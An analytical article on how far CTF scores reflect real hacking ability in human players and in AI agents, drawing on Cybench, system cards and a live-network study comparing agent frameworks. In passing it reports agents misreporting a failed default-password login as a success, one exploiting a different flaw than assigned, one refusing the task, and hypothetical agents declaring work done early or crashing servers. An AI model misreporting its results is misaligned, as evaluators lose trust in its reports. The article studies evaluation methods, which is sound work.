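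Players may not want new formats. *A Look Back on HFCTF 2026 and Where Are We Headed* (dax, 2026) describes two experiments at the contest held by Hackfest, a Canadian conference. One was a challenge that teams had to keep defending, which tied up a member for the whole event. The other rewarded the first team to solve a challenge, but some players thought this depended mostly on which challenge a team happened to open first. Most players preferred the usual scoring.

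### Separate scoreboards

Hackfest's other change, which was more popular, let players choose between a contest that allowed AI and one that didn't. Twice as many chose the one without AI. The organisers had to act as "AI police", and some volunteers disliked questioning teams they suspected of cheating with AI. Both groups got the same challenges, because writing a second set would have required twice as many designers or twice as much work.

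On a feedback form from Ph0wn, another 2026 contest, 80% of players had no complaint about AI, according to *CTFs and AI*. That includes the 30% who said they just wanted to win, with or without AI. An employer can't learn much about those players' unaided skill from a contest that allows AI.

UMassCTF (2026), at the University of Massachusetts, split its contest into divisions in April. Its "Old Fashioned" division let players ask a chatbot questions or get help with scripts, but not hand a whole challenge to an agent. The organisers relied on players' honour and offered no prizes in this division, to remove the incentive to cheat.

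The honour system works only as long as a good place in the human division brings no reward. If employers began to prefer applicants who did well without AI, a good place could help someone get a job, and players would have much more reason to cheat.

### Asking players to explain their solutions

RITSEC's organisers also asked suspected teams how they had solved particular challenges. People who had done the work answered enthusiastically and often had opinions about the challenge. Most of the others sent perfectly formatted documents that were obviously AI-written. CyLab is developing challenges in which players must find the flag and also explain their method and its limits.

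An employer can do this in an interview, since speaking in person leaves less room for AI help than writing does. A candidate might still have studied her agent's solution beforehand, so the interviewer should change the problem. If she solved one like the Cryptopals problem with the repeated secret number, the interviewer could ask what she would try if the numbers never repeated but were slightly predictable. Someone who understood the attack should have some idea where to start.

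This takes a skilled interviewer perhaps half an hour per candidate, which is too long for a recruiter with 1,000 applications. Much of the appeal of a contest record was that it gave firms an easy way to choose whom to interview, and they lose that benefit if they can trust the record only after the interview.

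## What readers of AI agents' CTF scores assume about people

AI companies and government institutes also use CTF challenges to measure how well AI agents can hack. In *Cybench*, Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) turned 40 challenges from four contests into a test that anyone can run on an agent. They wrote, without a citation, that "carefully chosen CTFs can serve as effective proxies for real-world hacking". They also acknowledged that some challenges are toy puzzles, and that a challenge usually demonstrates a single skill while a real attack may chain several flaws.

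Until recently, only people could have shown whether good CTF scores and good hacking go together, and nobody has published that correlation for people.

### Agents ranked against people

Zhang and colleagues rated each challenge by how long the fastest human team took to solve it in the original contest. These first-solve times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. Without step-by-step guidance, the agents of 2024 solved only challenges with a first-solve time of 11 minutes or less.

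Other researchers enter agents in the contests themselves. Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025) entered OpenAI's GPT-5 in elite CTFs. It placed 25th in one of the year's hardest, ahead of 93% of the human field. It finished between the teams ranked third and seventh in the world. AI models had recently reached gold-medal level in mathematics and programming contests, and Reworr and colleagues wrote that their result showed AI to be "similarly good at hacking".

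An AI agent's rank against people depends heavily on which people compete. Anthropic entered its model Claude in seven competitions in 2025, partly to compare it with human entrants. At picoCTF, Claude came 297th of 10,460 teams, in the top 3%. But only 6,533 of those teams solved anything, and among them Claude was in the top 5%. The following month, it solved no challenges at PlaidCTF or in the DEF CON qualifier, which are much harder.

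The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) still describes its challenges by human skill level, from "technical non-expert" to "expert". Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the Anthropic model solved the expert challenges 73% of the time in spring 2026. AISI said that even the expert challenges test specific skills in isolation, so it also ran a simulated 32-step attack on a company network.

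Some developers have stopped using these tests. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic said the model had solved each of the 35 Cybench challenges it attempted in all ten tries. By June, Anthropic no longer ran Cybench on new models. OpenAI also retired its internal CTF set, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

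Both companies said they dropped CTFs because the tests were saturated. Once every new model scores close to 100%, the scores can't be used to compare them. Neither company based its decision on a finding that good scores don't go with real attacking ability. Harder challenges would spread the scores out again, but wouldn't show whether they reflect that ability.

Human baselines are also getting harder to find. AI agents probably account for many of the five-minute solves at picoCTF in 2026, so anyone who compares an agent with the first-solve time from a recent open contest may be comparing it with another agent.

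### The step from people to agents

The reasoning behind these comparisons usually goes like this:

1. People who do very well in CTFs are capable attackers.
2. This agent does as well in CTFs as those people.
3. So this agent is a capable attacker.

The claim about people is weaker than it sounds, even if contests predict real work as well as the average work-sample test does in other occupations, with a correlation of 0.33. If both measures follow the usual bell curve, someone who beats 93% of the entrants is 1.48 standard deviations above their average. The best prediction for her real-world work is then

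0.33 × 1.48 = 0.49

standard deviations above average, which would put her ahead of about 69% of the entrants.

Applying this to an agent also assumes that abilities which go together in people go together in the agent. A contest tests only some of the abilities an attacker needs, but it can still be informative about a person, because people who have those abilities tend to have the rest. Somebody who can exploit memory errors has usually spent years with computers, so she probably also knows how company networks fit together and notices when a result looks wrong. Thomas Ptacek's claim about people who can carry out very hard attacks is a strong version of this argument.

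But that claim is about how people acquire skills, and an AI model acquires them differently. A language model trained on repair manuals could get every question right on the US military's test of automotive knowledge, but its score wouldn't show that it could change a clutch.

Some evidence suggests that agents and people find the same challenges hard. On Cybench, most of the agents' attempts succeeded on challenges that the fastest human team solved within 11 minutes, and none succeeded on challenges that took longer. In a Hack The Box contest in March 2025, Claude solved 19 of 20 challenges, and the one it missed was the one the fewest human teams solved. This makes it more reasonable to compare agents with people inside a contest, but it doesn't show whether an agent has the abilities that contests leave out.

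### Equal scores, different attackers

Suppose a person and an agent each solve 20 of the 40 challenges in a weekend contest, and each then gets a week to test the city council's network.

The person needed the whole weekend to solve her 20 challenges, while the agent solved its 20 in the first hour and then made no progress. On the council's network, she works slowly and gets tired, but on Friday she remembers an odd account name she saw on Monday, and she phones the council before touching a fragile server. The agent can check every machine overnight, but its working memory fills up, so it has to continue from its own summaries, which may leave out the account name. It may also declare the job finished on Monday afternoon, or crash the fragile server.

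The council can infer very little from their equal scores about which of them would do better. The agent could be the worse attacker, or the better one if the network is large and the flaws are simple.

At an invitation-only contest run by Airbnb, Anthropic's Claude solved 13 of 30 challenges within an hour and rose to fourth place. It solved only two more in the next two days and finished 39th of about 180 teams. In a network-defence competition, Claude could never log in to one server, which showed every visitor an animated aquarium. Any human competitor would have ignored the animation, but its text pictures of fish filled Claude's working memory. A new copy of Claude then took over with a summary that described the fish but didn't mention that it was supposed to be logging in.

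Consistency is another ability that people's scores let readers take for granted. For OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), testers ran each professional-level CTF challenge 16 times and reported a measure called pass@12, which counts a challenge as solved if at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. An agent that succeeds in only a fifth of its attempts would pass with a probability of

1 − 0.8^12 = 93%

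A person who has solved a challenge once can nearly always solve it again. Evaluators have to check whether an agent can, and OpenAI used a different test for that. On a client's network, 11 failed attempts might crash something or alert the defenders.

Agents' judgement may also lag behind their other skills. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 includes an assessment by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR found the model especially strong at tasks with clear measures of success and plenty of feedback, but below expert level at those that required the most judgement. METR was assessing AI research, not hacking, but few tasks have a clearer measure of success than a CTF challenge.

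### One model in two frameworks

The most direct evidence comes from Lin and colleagues, who compared agents with ten professionals on a university network. An agent consists of a language model and a framework, the software that runs the model's commands and manages its memory. Lin and colleagues tested GPT-5 in several frameworks, including ARTEMIS, which they built themselves, and CyAgent, which Zhang and colleagues had built for Cybench.

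The original CyAgent works in a single loop and keeps only its last three steps in memory. In ARTEMIS, a supervisor gives tasks to sub-agents, several of which can work at once. ARTEMIS also keeps notes and a task list, and a separate module checks each finding before submitting it.

| Framework | Model | Cybench challenges solved | Score on the live network |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS | GPT-5 | 48.6% | 53.2 |
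| CyAgent | GPT-5 | 45.9% | 19.4 |
| CyAgent | Claude Sonnet 4 | 35% | 23.6 |

The two GPT-5 percentages match 18 and 17 solved challenges out of 37, so the frameworks seem to have differed by one challenge, which Lin and colleagues attributed to chance. On the live network, GPT-5 scored 2.7 times as high with ARTEMIS as with CyAgent. It beat five of the ten professionals with ARTEMIS and none with CyAgent.

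Running time explains part of the gap. CyAgent stopped after just under two hours, while ARTEMIS ran for 16, though the researchers counted only the first ten. But OpenAI's framework, Codex, stopped in under 20 minutes and still scored 38.6 with GPT-5. In two other frameworks, GPT-5 found nothing. One refused the task, and the other got stuck while mapping the network.

ARTEMIS had more trouble noticing flaws than exploiting them. Lin and colleagues chose four flaws that people had found and ARTEMIS had missed, then gave it hints of varying detail. It found each flaw at least once with the right hint, but at most one of the four when the hint named only the machine. Players in every CTF challenge already have part of such a hint, because they know there is a flaw to find. *PACEbench* (2025), which introduces a rival test for agents, calls this a "presumption of guilt".

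The agent's other mistakes also differed from the professionals'. Only 55% of the findings from GPT-5 in ARTEMIS were valid, compared with at least 75% for every human tester. ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with a default password when the server had only sent it back to the login page, which a person looking at the screen would have seen immediately.

The AI agent ARTEMIS broke into an old server that none of the ten professionals did. The server's encryption was so outdated that modern browsers refused to open its control page, and the professionals gave up. ARTEMIS used a command-line tool that can skip the check that stopped the browsers.

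The comparison shows that two agents with almost the same CTF score can do very different work on a real network. It doesn't show that CTF scores are useless for comparing agents, because two nearly equal scores are an extreme case of range restriction. The table's last row adds some variation in CTF scores. Claude Sonnet 4 solved fewer Cybench challenges than GPT-5 in the same framework but scored higher on the network, though only by 4.2 points, which is less than a single finding can add to the score.

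Lin and colleagues ran each combination only once on the network and acknowledged having too few results for statistical tests. They had designed ARTEMIS for long jobs of this kind, so a large gain there is unsurprising. The university's staff also knew about the test and allowed some actions they would normally have blocked. The models date from 2025, and the choice of framework may matter more or less for the newer ones that have overtaken them.

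OpenAI saw a similar result with GPT-5.3-Codex, which did no better than its predecessor on professional-level CTF challenges but completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with its predecessor's 8. In one attack, the model had to realise that a server was running a modified program, find a copy and work out how to attack it. In a CTF, the instructions would have identified the program to examine.

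### Uses that need no evidence from people

People who use CTF benchmarks can reply that they don't need to know anything about human players. If a new model solves more of the same challenges than the last one, it has improved at something. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) uses CTF scores this way, reporting a rise from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November.

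This is a sound use of the scores, within limits. The CTF results for GPT-5.3-Codex did not show its improvement at longer attacks, and tests show even less when scores are close to the maximum. Epoch AI, a research group, found that Claude Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits, but this was hard to see in the early comparisons because scores on many of the benchmarks were near the maximum.

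A CTF score can also set a lower bound on an agent's ability. An agent that exploits a flaw copied from real software can exploit that flaw under those conditions, however well or poorly contest results predict job performance in people. OpenAI treats its evaluations as lower bounds because agents might do better with a better framework or more time.

Evaluators have to check how the agent succeeded. On a test of known browser flaws, GPT-6 Astra failed to exploit the one it was given, then recalled a different one from its training and used that. Even a legitimate solution sets a lower bound only on the agent's ability to exploit flaws of that kind. It doesn't show whether the agent could find such a flaw unprompted in a company's network or exploit it without being noticed.

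Low scores are harder to interpret. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI treated excelling at CTFs and two other tests as necessary, but not sufficient, for a "High" rating in cybersecurity. That assumes an agent that does badly at CTFs can't be a serious attacker. The evidence from people doesn't support this, since someone can be a good tester without ever having played a CTF. The results from the university network don't support it either. The agent that came second there used several models as supervisors, but all its sub-agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4, which had solved only 35% of Cybench in CyAgent.

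Researchers could instead test directly whether agents' CTF scores predict their performance on realistic networks, by running many agents on both. This would be easier than the equivalent study of people, because agents can attack identical copies of a network as often as the researchers like, and the sample can include weak agents, whereas employers have already screened out weak candidates from the professional workforce. Lin and colleagues plan to build copies of their test environment that others can run. The main statistical difficulty is that 100 runs of one model are more like one person tested 100 times than 100 people tested once, so the study would need many different models and frameworks.
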